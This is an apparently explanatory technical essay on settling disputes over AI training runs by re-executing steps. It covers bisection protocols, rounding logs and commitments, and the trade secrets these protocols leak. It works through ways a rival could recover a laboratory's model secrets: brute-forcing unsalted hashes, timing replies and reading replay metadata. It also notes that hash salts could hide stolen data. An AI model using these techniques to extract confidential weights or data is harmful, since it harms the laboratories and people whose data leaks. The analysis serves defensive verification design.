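# Protecting weights, data and algorithmic secrets when a disputed training step is re-run

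## How a training dispute is settled, and why settling it threatens secrets

Developers of large AI models may claim that they stayed below an agreed amount of computing power, kept a certain kind of data out of training, or ran exactly the job a customer paid for. A customer, a regulator, a competitor or another government may doubt such a claim. The most direct test is re-execution, which means running part of the training again from the recorded inputs and checking whether it produces the recorded outputs. Whoever does this needs the model, data and code for that part of the training, which are among the developer's most closely guarded secrets.

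Three roles recur in designs for such a test. The trainer (many papers say "prover") ran the training, makes the claim and owns the secrets. The challenger disputes the claim. The referee decides who is right, and may be a person, an institution or a piece of software. In commerce, these might be a cloud provider, its customer and a court. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the case between states, where governments check each other's compliance with rules on models, data and code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that past verification regimes had to avoid leaking security secrets, and to a lesser extent trade secrets, to be politically acceptable. They also warn that many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or stress-tested.

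### A training step and its record

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets the weights by repeating one short procedure, the training step. The program takes a batch of examples from the training data and runs them through the network (the forward pass), which yields predictions and a measure of their error, the loss. It then works backwards through the network and computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Last, the optimizer turns the gradient into new weights. In the simplest case

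w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients, and these take up twice as much space as the weights themselves. Repeating step t exactly therefore takes the weights, the optimizer's averages, the batch, the code and the random seed.

During training, trainers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer's state at chosen steps. Publishing a checkpoint would reveal the model, so the trainer can instead publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the checkpoint's contents and need not reveal them. The commitment is usually a hash, such as the 32-byte output of SHA-256. Changing one bit of the checkpoint produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second checkpoint with the same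 hash, so the trainer cannot swap the file later without detection. For a long run, the trainer can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root remains. The root fixes every checkpoint, and a few hashes along one branch are enough to prove that a given checkpoint belongs to the set.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

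Suppose two parties run the same program from the same starting point and end with different models. There must be a first step where they started with the same state and produced different ones. They can find it by bisection. They compare hashes at the midpoint of the run; if the hashes match, the step is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the remaining section until one step is left, which takes about twenty comparisons for a run of a million steps. The referee then repeats that step and checks whose result matches. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this approach, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs. It lets a referee with far too little compute to repeat the whole run still judge it correctly, as long as one of the parties is honest.

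Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to machine learning in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to pool many untrusted computers into a market for training. Their search has two stages. In the first, each party keeps N checkpoints spread over the run and sends all the hashes to the referee in one message, which is quicker than strict halving when there are fewer than a hundred checkpoints. The referee finds the first hash that differs. Both parties then re-run only the interval leading up to it, saving checkpoints more often, and the cycle repeats until the interval is one step long. The extra work for each party is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …, or 1/(N−1) of the original run, which is a little over 5% for N = 20 and about 1% for N = 100. More checkpoints need more storage, however. For the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Arun and colleagues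 estimate a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100.

Even one training step of a large model is a lot for a referee to re-run, so the second stage breaks the step into individual operations. The parties write the step out as a computational graph, with one node per operation (such as a matrix multiplication), covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update in an agreed order. For each node they record the operation's type and settings, the nodes it connects to, and hashes of its input and output tensors (arrays of numbers). Each party sends the referee the hashes of its node records, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. The checkpoint hash used in the first stage is the Merkle root of these same node hashes, so a party cannot describe the step one way in the first stage and another way in the second.

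Both parties then open their record of the disputed node, and what happens next depends on where the records differ:

- If they differ on the type of operation or its connections, the referee consults the specification of the model.
- If they differ on an input, the referee traces where the input came from. A Merkle proof settles the matter for a value from the starting checkpoint, and the undisputed record of an earlier node settles it for an intermediate result.
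- If the inputs match and the outputs do not, the referee takes the input tensors, performs the operation and compares.

Only the last case requires much computing. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation instead of a whole step cuts the referee's computing and communication by two orders of magnitude, and that even the largest operations in a typical language model need dozens of megabytes of memory to check.

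This efficiency depends on extensive disclosure. The referee holds the graph, the starting weights and the training data. The transcript of the dispute, which contains everything the parties send to each other and to the referee, describes the model's structure node by node. This disclosure matters little to Gensyn's customers, who wrote the specification themselves and want to know whether a stranger's computer followed it.

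Arun and colleagues implemented the protocol, but their published benchmarks measure its reproducible arithmetic, not a dispute carried through to a verdict. Gensyn reports in *Verde Verification System In Production* that it has deployed the system in Judge, its product for prediction markets on evaluations. This is the company's own account, and it concerns evaluating models, not training them. Work on the arithmetic continues, and a poster about it won the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Best Poster Award* (2026).

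*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a second design, in which a client who suspects the trainer of poisoning the data, planting a backdoor or cutting the run short calls in an auditor to act as challenger. The trainer gives the auditor the training parameters, the architecture and the random seed. The auditor repeats the entire training on its own machines, hashes the weights at the same intervals as the trainer, and builds its own Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots of the two trees match, the dispute ends. If they differ, the auditor works down the tree, asking the trainer for its value at each node, until it finds two consecutive checkpoints where their hashes agree at the first but differ at the second. A judge with very little computing power can examine that one interval and penalise the trainer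 for bad training or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who withholds a requested value past the deadline fails the audit.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

Hashes match only if the results being compared are identical to the last bit, and two computers doing the same calculation do not always get identical results. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most training split each large multiplication among thousands of threads, and chips with different numbers of cores and different caches split it differently. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings on three types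 of Nvidia GPU, and the trained models still differed. A dispute game that compared hashes from such machines would therefore find honest trainers at fault.

One solution is to fix the order of operations, as RepOps, a library by Arun and colleagues, does. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps lets the chip compute the entries in any order but always adds the products within an entry in the same sequence. This slows training. A one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer to train than with Nvidia's optimised routines on a 40-gigabyte A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The library so far handles only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU in each setup, and Arun and colleagues leave training spread over many chips to future work. It is therefore far from handling the large-scale training that interests Baker and colleagues,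 which uses thousands of chips for months.

Srivastava and colleagues solve the problem with rounding logs instead. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most discrepancies because they start in the last digits. A few values fall so close to the boundary between two roundings that one machine rounds up and the other down. For these, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. With the logs, full training of ResNet-50 (an image model with 23 million parameters) and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (a language model with 117 million) gave identical results across all pairings of the three GPU types. The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. The logs took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and nearly 100 for ResNet-50, although the auditor needed fewer than one logged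 value in ten million.

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the discrepancies will stay in the last digits, and that the logs are bulky. They attribute the GPT-2 log to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but it came from the much smaller version, so they may understate the size problem. A trainer who knows the auditor's hardware could also choose how to round in the n close cases, and so pick among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think the trainer could not use this to plant a backdoor of its choosing, but they leave a full answer to later work.

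A looser approach accepts a re-run whose weights are close to the recorded ones. This avoids slow arithmetic and logs, but it rules out comparing hashes, because the hashes of two nearly equal checkpoints are no more alike than those of two unrelated ones. The person or system measuring the distance needs the actual weights. The tolerance also allows some forgery, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several attacks that exploit it.

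Reproducing a computation bit for bit also exposes confidential information, because the other side needs the replay metadata. This includes which chips and software the trainer used, how it divided the work among the chips, and which examples went into each batch. A trainer with its own fast arithmetic routines must either disclose them or switch to a slower public library before the run begins.

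### What a rival would gain

Baker and colleagues count model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the AI industry's highly sensitive information. They do not estimate what each is worth, so the values that follow are judgments about what a competitor could do with it.

The weights are the finished product, so a rival who copies them can privately run the model, fine-tune it and strip out its safeguards without paying for the training. Checkpoints from late in a run are probably worth nearly as much as the final one. The training data may have taken years to collect, license and clean, and it can contain personal information about users, so a leak could harm people who have no part in the dispute.

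Architecture, meaning the types and sizes of the layers and how they connect, matters to a rival mainly where it departs from published designs, because knowing about a departure saves the rival the experiments needed to find it. The same is largely true of the optimizer and data recipes, which include the learning-rate schedule, the batch sizes, the mixture and order of the data, and the share of reinforcement learning. A competitor with plenty of chips might prefer the recipe to the weights, since the recipe would improve all its later models and the weights would give it only one. Low-level engineering, such as hand-tuned code for particular chips or a clever way of splitting a model across thousands of them, makes every future run cheaper.

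These secrets also differ in size, which affects how to protect them. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in 32-bit precision take up 32 gigabytes, and those of frontier models take up far more, but an inspector can memorize a learning-rate schedule. Searching people at the door and throttling the network connection may prevent the weights from leaking, but these measures do little to protect a training recipe.

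### The missing challenger

Verde and the auditor scheme both assume that the challenger has already run the same computation, which becomes a serious obstacle once the trainer has secrets. In Verde, two providers receive the same job. In the auditor scheme, the trainer hands over whatever the auditor needs to repeat the computation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends refereed delegation to judging black-box models with the help of two competing provers, whose advantage over the referee may be computing power, access to the truth or knowledge of the models. A rival laboratory or state may have plenty of computing power, but it lacks knowledge of the trainer's model.

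Without the weights and data, a rival cannot compute its own hashes to compare with the trainer's at the midpoint, so the halving never starts. The rival can only say that it does not believe the claim. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion of limitations. They note that when a company fine-tunes its own closed model for customers, the scheme works only with auditors to whom the company is willing to show the weights. In a dispute between competitors, that condition rules out the challenger.

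This is the central difficulty, and there are two broad ways around it. The first is to run a second copy of the computation behind a barrier, in a place the challenger trusts but cannot see into, and release only the verdict. The barrier can be walls and guards, or an enclave, a region of a chip whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Bisection then works as before, but the copy still needs the trainer's inputs, and copying the entire run takes as much computation as the original. The second is to replace bisection with spot checks. The trainer commits to its records in advance, and the referee re-runs a few randomly chosen segments to see whether each recorded checkpoint leads to the next. This avoids a second full run, but the segments are still secret, so spot checks need either a smaller barrier or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation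 is correct without revealing anything else about its private inputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that such a proof takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as the work it verifies.

Spot checks also give weaker assurance than bisection. Bisection against an honest duplicate finds the false step anywhere in the run, but a spot check finds it only if the sample includes that step. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which a trainer joins records of different training runs. Every segment is sound except at the few joints, which a random sample will probably miss, so the referee needs tests that take little compute and cover every segment. A trainer could also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Re-running this code gives exactly the same weights, so a person or program has to examine the code and data to catch the trick. This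 trick isn't possible in Verde, because the client wrote the specification. When the trainer wrote the specification and keeps it secret, the referee has to examine more of the trainer's secrets than the re-run alone would require.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early and influential statement of the confidentiality requirement. It proposes a way to check that companies and states follow rules on large training runs. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in memory. The trainer would keep a record of each run, including its hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure), its data in order and its intermediate checkpoints. Shavit calls this record a "training transcript", though it is not an exchange of messages in a dispute. Inspectors would sample chips and ask for the record that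 accounts for each fingerprint.

Shavit lists several practical requirements, including that the system should not pose a high risk of leaking weights, training data or hyperparameters. He gives four reasons why an inspector cannot simply repeat the training. The trainer would refuse to reveal the inputs, and the repetition would take as much computing as the original. Hardware noise would make the two runs diverge, and a trainer might construct a false record that ends at the right weights.

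Shavit addresses the first of these by separating the commitment from the data. The trainer initially gives the inspector only hashes of the record. Later it loads the real data into a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, performs k training updates from one checkpoint, and tests whether the result falls within a small distance of the recorded value. It reports only "passed" or "failed". Re-running only selected segments limits the computation needed, and the tolerance allows for noise. Shavit leaves the danger of false records unresolved and calls for research into methods that are provably hard to fool. The trainer could partly address this danger by committing to its data and settings before the run starts, but he sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model generates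 its training data as it goes.

Even in theory, the scheme leaks a little information. The trainer may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints so that the inspector can choose which segments to test. Shavit suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could establish those distances without revealing the checkpoints. He presents the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved parts. Its lasting contribution is the requirement that an inspector be able to check the training without seeing it.

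### Cheating from both sides

Trainers can cheat in many ways, from shortening a run to training on forbidden data and submitting a cleaned-up record. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes states that spend potentially billions of dollars to subvert verification.

Shavit treats the trainer as a "covert adversary", a notion Aumann and Lindell introduced to cryptography in 2007 in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Until then, cryptographers had mostly considered two types of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious one may do anything, and protocols that defended against it were very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought many businesses and diplomats fall in between and would cheat only if they were unlikely to be caught. Their definition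 requires a protocol to detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a deterrence factor between 0 and 1. In one of their constructions, a party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other side opens one at random to inspect it, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a later refinement that also lets the honest side prove the cheating to outsiders without revealing any honest party's data, which is useful when the evidence has to persuade a court or a treaty body.

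Suppose a trainer that cheats is caught with probability ε. Let G be its gain if it goes undetected and L the penalty if it is caught, and assume that a caught trainer also loses the gain. Cheating is profitable on average only if (1 − ε)G exceeds εL. With ε = 9/10, a penalty of more than one ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating.

The challenger can also cheat, by raising disputes in order to learn secrets, and this is harder to deter. A trainer caught breaking a rule may have to withdraw the model, but a challenger caught copying weights still has them. Because the challenger keeps its gain G whether or not it is caught, the penalty has to exceed G/ε, where ε is the chance of detection. That is more than the full value of what it took. Aumann and Lindell state that their guarantee does not prevent successful cheating. A cheat may obtain the other side's private information, and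 the protocol guarantees only a fair chance of detecting it.

The dispute games described above give such a challenger considerable power. In the auditor scheme, the auditor steers the descent through the tree, so a rival acting as auditor could invent a disagreement at any step and lead the referee there. It would lose the dispute, but it might consider the penalty worth accepting if it, or a referee under its influence, could see the opened values. The trainer cannot safely refuse to answer, since Srivastava and colleagues count silence as a failed audit and Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt. Shavit would also have inspectors keep some of their tests secret so that trainers cannot prepare for them, which is hard to reconcile with a trainer's wish to know which program will read its weights.

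A challenger may also be able to learn secrets without breaking any rule. It can file a dispute properly, answer every message honestly, accept the verdict and study what it received along the way. Penalties don't work against this kind of opponent, called semi-honest, because it has committed no offence. The trainer's only defence is to make sure that the messages an honest dispute requires reveal little.

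## What the bisection record reveals about architecture and methods

Suppose two parties dispute a training run of one million steps, each consisting of 100,000 operations. Bisection isolates the disputed step in about 20 comparisons and the operation in another 17. If each party sends one 32-byte hash per comparison, it sends less than 1.2 kilobytes in total, which is too little to contain a large model. But for the hashes to be interpretable, the parties must also declare facts about how the trainer builds its models.

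| Stage | What each party sends | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claims | Number of steps, final hash | Length of the run |
| Comparisons 1 to 20 | One hash at a time | Which step is in dispute, and how long each reply takes |
| Before comparison 21 | Ordered graph of the step's operations | Layers, operation types, tensor shapes, optimizer |
| Comparisons 21 to 37 | One hash at a time | Which operation is in dispute |
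| After comparison 37 | Record of one operation | Its type, settings and connections, and the hashes of its tensors |

All 37 comparisons carry only hashes. The first 20 need no graph because training steps are already numbered. The other 17 need a declared graph because both parties must agree on a list of operations before they can refer to one by number. The referee could match these hashes by position without knowing what the operations are, and would need the graph only if the two records differed on an operation's type or connections. A trainer could therefore give the referee a commitment to the graph and open it later, if at all. Arun and colleagues had no reason to do this in Verde, where the client wrote the graph.

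Verde's parties send their hashes in larger groups. With 100 checkpoints at each level, each party sends about 300 hashes to isolate one step in a million. Each then sends a list of node hashes, which takes up 3.2 megabytes for 100,000 operations. From that list, an observer can count the operations exactly and compare their hashes with one another. The first-level hashes also show how often the trainer saved a checkpoint and, given an estimate of the model's size, how much storage it set aside.

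### What the declared graph shows

A language model repeats the same group of operations in every layer, so anyone with the graph can count the repeats to find the depth. The shapes of the weight matrices give the width and the exact number of weights. An operation that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks reveals a mixture-of-experts design. The graph also includes the optimizer's update, so it shows the formula for any new optimizer. Arun and colleagues note that software can derive the backward pass from the forward pass. A trainer that declares its forward pass and optimizer has therefore declared almost the whole step.

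Zero-knowledge proofs can still reveal these details. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof, or the program that checks it, encodes the training procedure and so leaves it public, even though the procedure is often a trade secret.

The layout of a record can reveal a model's structure even without a graph. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes audits for the fine-tuning of proprietary models, arranges hashes in a grid, with blocks of layers along one side and blocks of steps along the other. The grid's size shows how many blocks the model has. Larger blocks reveal less, but each re-run then takes more computation.

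*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that keeps the training specification private and publishes six Merkle roots per layer at every step. They say that the public metadata reveals only the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, which regulators would know anyway. But it may reveal more, because the auditor checks random entries of a tensor and has to know how many entries there are to sample them uniformly. The trainer could keep that number private by having the proof system turn a random seed into positions internally.

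### What response times show

Reply times can reveal a model's size, because larger models take longer to hash. Arun and colleagues timed how long an Apple M3 computer took to hash the weights and Adam's averages. It took less than a second for a 66-million-parameter model, about 2.5 seconds for a one-billion-parameter Llama and about 15 seconds for the eight-billion-parameter version. The eight-billion-parameter model has 96 gigabytes to hash, so the speed was about 6.4 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a five-minute reply implies about 1.9 terabytes, or 160 billion parameters at 12 bytes each. This estimate is a lower bound because a trainer can split the hashing among many machines. If the trainer computed the hashes during the original run, it can reply at once, and the delay doesn't reveal the model's size.

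Re-running an interval is harder to disguise. In the example, 100 checkpoints divide the run into intervals of 10,000 steps. If a party needs ten hours to repeat one, each step takes 3.6 seconds. Suppose the trainer has also declared that the run used 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that each batch held four million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight per token, so the number of weights is about

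N ≈ 10²⁵ / (6 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹

or 420 billion. Each step takes 10¹⁹ operations, so the cluster performs about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Dividing by the number of chips, which a rival may know from purchase records, shows how efficiently the laboratory uses its hardware. The calculation fails if the trainer repeats the interval on a different cluster, but it needs no tensor and no graph.

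### Equal hashes and guessable contents

Equal inputs produce equal hashes, so an observer can tell when something has not changed. If a record contains a separate hash for each layer's weights, a frozen layer shows the same hash at every step until the trainer unfreezes it. A batch that returns later in the run produces the same hash as before, which shows how often the trainer repeats data. Some models reuse attention tensors in several layers to save memory, and a record with a root for each layer would show this reuse as repeated roots.

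Verde reveals less of this because each node record also contains the node's connections, so the same tensor at two places in the graph gives two different node hashes. The nodes that load weights or data from storage can still match between steps, but one dispute yields node hashes for only one step, so a challenger would have to raise a second dispute to compare them.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proofs of inference, reports that ten separate registrations of the same configuration printed identical fingerprints for the weights and two sets of calibration values. The matches showed that registration was reproducible, but any observer could also infer from them that the ten entries were one model.

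Guessing is a more serious danger, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches, even though nobody can reverse SHA-256. Suppose a trainer publishes the hash of a short settings file, and a rival has a list of plausible values with 128 depths, 256 widths, 32 numbers of attention heads, 64 batch sizes, 1,024 learning rates and 16 warm-up lengths. That makes 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At 10¹⁰ hashes a second, the rival can try them all in under two minutes, and a match reveals every setting in the file.

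Whether a hash gives away the data behind it depends on how many plausible values that data could have. A few hundred gigabytes of newly trained weights are safe because nobody can list the possibilities. But a rival can identify a checkpoint copied from a public model by hashing every public model and looking for a match, and can identify batches of public text the same way. Adam's running averages start at zero, so at the start of a run the hash of each one depends only on the tensor's size and number format. A rival can find the size by hashing blocks of zeros until one matches.

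Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a commitment that combines the hash of the training specification with Merkle roots of the data and the initial weights. Their formula includes no salt (a long random secret that would defeat guessing). The specification does contain the master random seed, which serves the same purpose if it is long and random, but many programmers pick 42, which is easy to guess. A random 32-bit seed would be better but still inadequate, because a rival with a million candidate specifications would have 2⁵² hashes to try, which would take about five days at the same speed.

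### Salted commitments

To commit to a value x with a salt s, the trainer publishes

c = H(s ‖ x)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. To open the commitment, it reveals both s and x. Someone who has guessed x correctly still cannot confirm it without s. With a 128-bit salt, going through every possible salt for a single guess would take about 10²¹ years at 10¹⁰ hashes a second. The trainer cannot use the salt to change its claim later, since it would have to find a different pair with the same hash.

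A single salt for the whole run prevents guessing, but equal contents still have equal hashes. The trainer can fix this by deriving a different salt for each position from one secret key K, for example s(t, i) = H(K ‖ t ‖ i) for item i at step t. A frozen layer then has a new hash at every step, and revealing the salt for one position does not reveal K or the other salts. Each leaf of the Merkle tree needs its own salt because proving that one leaf belongs to the tree reveals the hash of the leaf next to it, which may contain a guessable setting. This takes almost no computing or storage, but a trainer that loses K can no longer open its commitments.

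Two parties can compare hashes only if they use the same salts. If the challenger computes x but does not know s, it cannot tell whether its result agrees with the trainer's. If the trainer gives it the key K, the challenger can compare results, but it can also test guesses against every hash it has seen. This would do no harm in Verde, where both parties already know the inputs, but a trainer facing a rival would be giving the key to the party it most wants to keep out. The two sides can withhold K from the referee and the public, who then learn only which hashes match. Hiding the contents from the challenger as well requires running the second copy of the computation where the challenger cannot read it. If K leaks years later, anyone who kept a transcript can test guesses against its hashes.

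Salts can also carry secrets out of a building. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that devices on a data centre's network cables record its traffic and send the other side only signed hashes, while the readable records stay on site. He assumes that the other side may be a state trying to steal weights, code and data. The trainer would recompute the outgoing hashes to check that they contain nothing else. But if a device chose its own salts, it could encode stolen data in them, and the hashes would still be correct. The parties would have to fix the salts, or the rule for deriving them, in advance.

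### Replay metadata

Replay metadata reveals details of the laboratory's engineering even if nobody inspects the computation graph. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what is needed to reproduce a model's answers bit for bit, including the exact type and number of GPUs, how the model is divided among them, the versions of drivers and low-level routines, the number formats, the batching policy and the state of the random-number generator. Reproducing a training run also requires the state of the optimizer and the data loader. A competitor can learn from such a list which chips a laboratory has and how it overcame the delays of moving data between them. A hostile state can also look up the known security flaws in each software version.

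Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested which of these facts affect the output bits. With the GPU model, software stack, number format, tensor parallelism (how many GPUs share each matrix) and batch size fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits, except with a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Different cards of the same model also agreed. Splitting successive layers among one, two or four GPUs did not change the bits, so a trainer might be able to keep that part of its layout secret. In inference, the batch size affected the bits, but the contents of the other requests in the batch did not. In training, each update adds up gradients from the whole batch, so the re-run needs all the examples.

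Withholding the metadata may not keep it secret. Cankaya describes rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced them. He built an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a language model's intermediate results on several Nvidia GPUs. A challenger who knows an operation's inputs and the hash of its output could emulate candidate setups until the hash matches. Some setups would remain indistinguishable, since different batch sizes sometimes gave the same bits. His tests covered only inference, and nobody has shown that the attack works on training records.

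The two published dispute schemes require trainers to disclose different information. Verde's trainers don't have to disclose their type of GPU because the scheme uses RepOps, but the referee still needs the graph, the inputs, and settings such as the optimizer and global batch size. The scheme by Srivastava and colleagues also allows different GPUs, but its trainer has to share the checkpoint interval, the rounding precision and the rounding logs as well as the inputs for the re-run.

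Even on their own, these logs reveal information about the model's structure. They contain one entry ("up", "down" or "ignore") for each value that a layer produces. At one byte per entry, the log for one training step is 92 megabytes for GPT-2 and 456 megabytes for ResNet-50. The size of a log therefore reveals the number of values, even if the log is encrypted, though compression makes the count less exact.

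A reader could probably recover the sequence of layer types from the record's contents, because the share of entries with a direction differs between types. The trainer records a direction only if rounding moves a value by more than a threshold, which it sets for each type of layer. Srivastava and colleagues found suitable thresholds of 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers for convolutions, 0.465 for linear layers and 0.499 for normalisation. If values are spread evenly across the gap, the share of entries with a direction is 1 − 2τ, where τ is the threshold. This is 39% for convolutions, 7% for linear layers and 0.2% for normalisation.

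A trainer can disclose less about its hardware if it accepts slower arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making a seven-billion-parameter Llama's training repeatable on a machine with eight H100 GPUs slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2%. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can repeat, step by step, on ordinary processors or on Nvidia or Apple GPUs. The training uses RepOps and fixes the order of batches and of communication between chips, so one device can replay what a cluster did. This goes well beyond the single-GPU setups in Verde, but the matrix multiplications run several times slower than in standard PyTorch.

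*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) takes a more limited approach, using routines that add numbers in an order determined only by the matrix shapes. Its linear layers produce identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, so the chip generation is no longer on the list of necessary facts, at least for those layers and for inference.

### The Arbitrum claim

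*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) made an early claim that bisection can keep a program private. It describes a system for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out digital money. Each contract runs on a simulated computer, and its creator appoints managers to watch over it. The cryptocurrency network acts as referee and stores only a hash of the computer's state. One manager asserts that running a certain number of instructions leads to a state with a certain hash, and another may challenge this. Bisection narrows the dispute to one instruction, and the asserter reveals only the parts of the state that instruction uses.

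Kalodner and colleagues conclude that a contract can run to completion with its code and execution kept private, revealing only its messages, its payments, their timing and "(saltable) hashes" of its state. They built a working prototype. They suggest a zero-knowledge proof for the last instruction as an extension, which would remove the small leak that a dispute causes.

Much of this protection against the referee could carry over to training. Arbitrum's simulated computer has a small public set of instructions, and the contract's code is part of the hashed state, so the referee can judge one instruction without seeing the others. A trainer could do the same by committing to its graph and revealing only the disputed node, with a Merkle proof that the node belongs to the graph. The number of steps would remain visible, as it was in the Arbitrum prototype, where one assertion showed that a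 contract had executed 2,897 instructions. The final disclosure would be much larger, since an Arbitrum instruction handles a few small values and a training operation handles whole tensors.

Arbitrum offers no protection against the challenger that could carry over to training. The challenger is another manager, who knows the code and data and has run the program. Arbitrum's privacy depends on choosing the possible challengers in advance from people who are allowed to know everything, and Kalodner and colleagues acknowledge that any manager can reveal information about the contract. They also criticise TrueBit, a similar system, because it lets anyone become a verifier and so has to let anyone learn the full state. A laboratory that let its rivals challenge its training through ordinary bisection would likewise have to let them learn the full state.

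### Padding, standard formats and closed transcripts

The parties in the example could hide the sizes of their runs and graphs by using dummy entries to pad every run to 2²⁰ steps and every graph to 2¹⁷ operations. The 31,072 extra operations would add about one megabyte to each party's list in Verde. Dummy steps leave the state unchanged, so their hashes would be equal and reveal them unless the parties added position-dependent salts. Hiding tensor shapes takes more work. Rounding both dimensions of a matrix up to the next power of two can nearly quadruple the data to hash, and a referee checking a multiplication of such matrices may have to do almost eight times the arithmetic.

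The parties can hide response times by answering only at fixed intervals, which must be long enough for the slowest honest reply. With one-hour intervals, 37 comparisons take a day and a half. Repeating 1% of a hundred-day run takes a day, so a schedule that includes re-runs would need correspondingly longer intervals.

With a standard graph format, trainers would describe their models using a public list of basic operations, such as the one in ONNX, the format Verde uses. This can conceal a laboratory's hand-tuned routines, because the graph shows only the ordinary multiplications and additions they perform, but a reader can still reconstruct a new kind of layer from its parts. The trainer also has to use slower standard arithmetic from the start of the run.

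Very detailed formats also conflict with fast code. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that fused routines, which combine several operations, never write their intermediate results to main memory, so the trainer cannot commit to those results separately. Treating each fused routine as one node avoids the problem and reveals less of the graph, but gives the referee a larger operation to check.

The parties can also encrypt their messages so that only the referee can read them, and have the referee tell the challenger nothing but the verdict. This hides the graph, the metadata, the response times and the location of the dispute from the challenger. However, the challenger can then no longer check whether the referee compared the hashes correctly. The referee also collects a detailed description of every disputed model, which makes it an attractive target for rivals.

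## What the final disputed operation reveals about weights and data

A referee that re-runs a disputed operation needs the actual numbers, not just their hashes. The operation determines what the referee learns, and a challenger can choose the operation by inventing a disagreement.

Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, is a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 126 layers and represents each token as a vector of 16,384 numbers. For much of the training, each batch held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The table lists what a referee would need to redo one operation for one sequence. The sizes assume 32 bits for each token ID, summed gradient and optimizer value, and 16 bits for every other number.

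| Operation | What the referee receives | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward multiplication | 872 million weights, 134 million activations | 2.0 GB |
| Attention, one of 128 heads | Queries, keys and values for every token | 6.3 MB |
| Gradient of one feed-forward matrix | 134 million activations, 436 million output gradients | 1.1 GB |
| Adding two such gradients | Twice 872 million gradient values | 7.0 GB |
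| Optimizer update of the matrix | Weights, two running averages, gradient, settings | 14 GB |
| Loading a sequence | 8,192 token numbers | 33 KB |

### Multiplications and attention

The feed-forward part of each layer multiplies activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes from the text, by matrices of 16,384 by 53,248. Each matrix holds 872 million weights, or 0.2% of the model, and takes up about 1.7 gigabytes. There are three in each layer and 378 in all, which together hold about four fifths of the model's weights. Meta split each matrix among eight GPUs. If the declared graph follows that layout, one disputed multiplication reveals 109 million weights, or 218 megabytes.

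Attention, the part of a layer that lets tokens draw on earlier tokens, exposes different information. Its weights are used in separate multiplications that produce three vectors per token, called the query, key and value. The attention operation then compares queries with keys and uses the results to mix the values. A referee that redoes this operation sees numbers derived from the text but no weights. It also sees the mask that sets which tokens may attend to which. Meta's mask keeps tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, so it would show where each document begins and ends.

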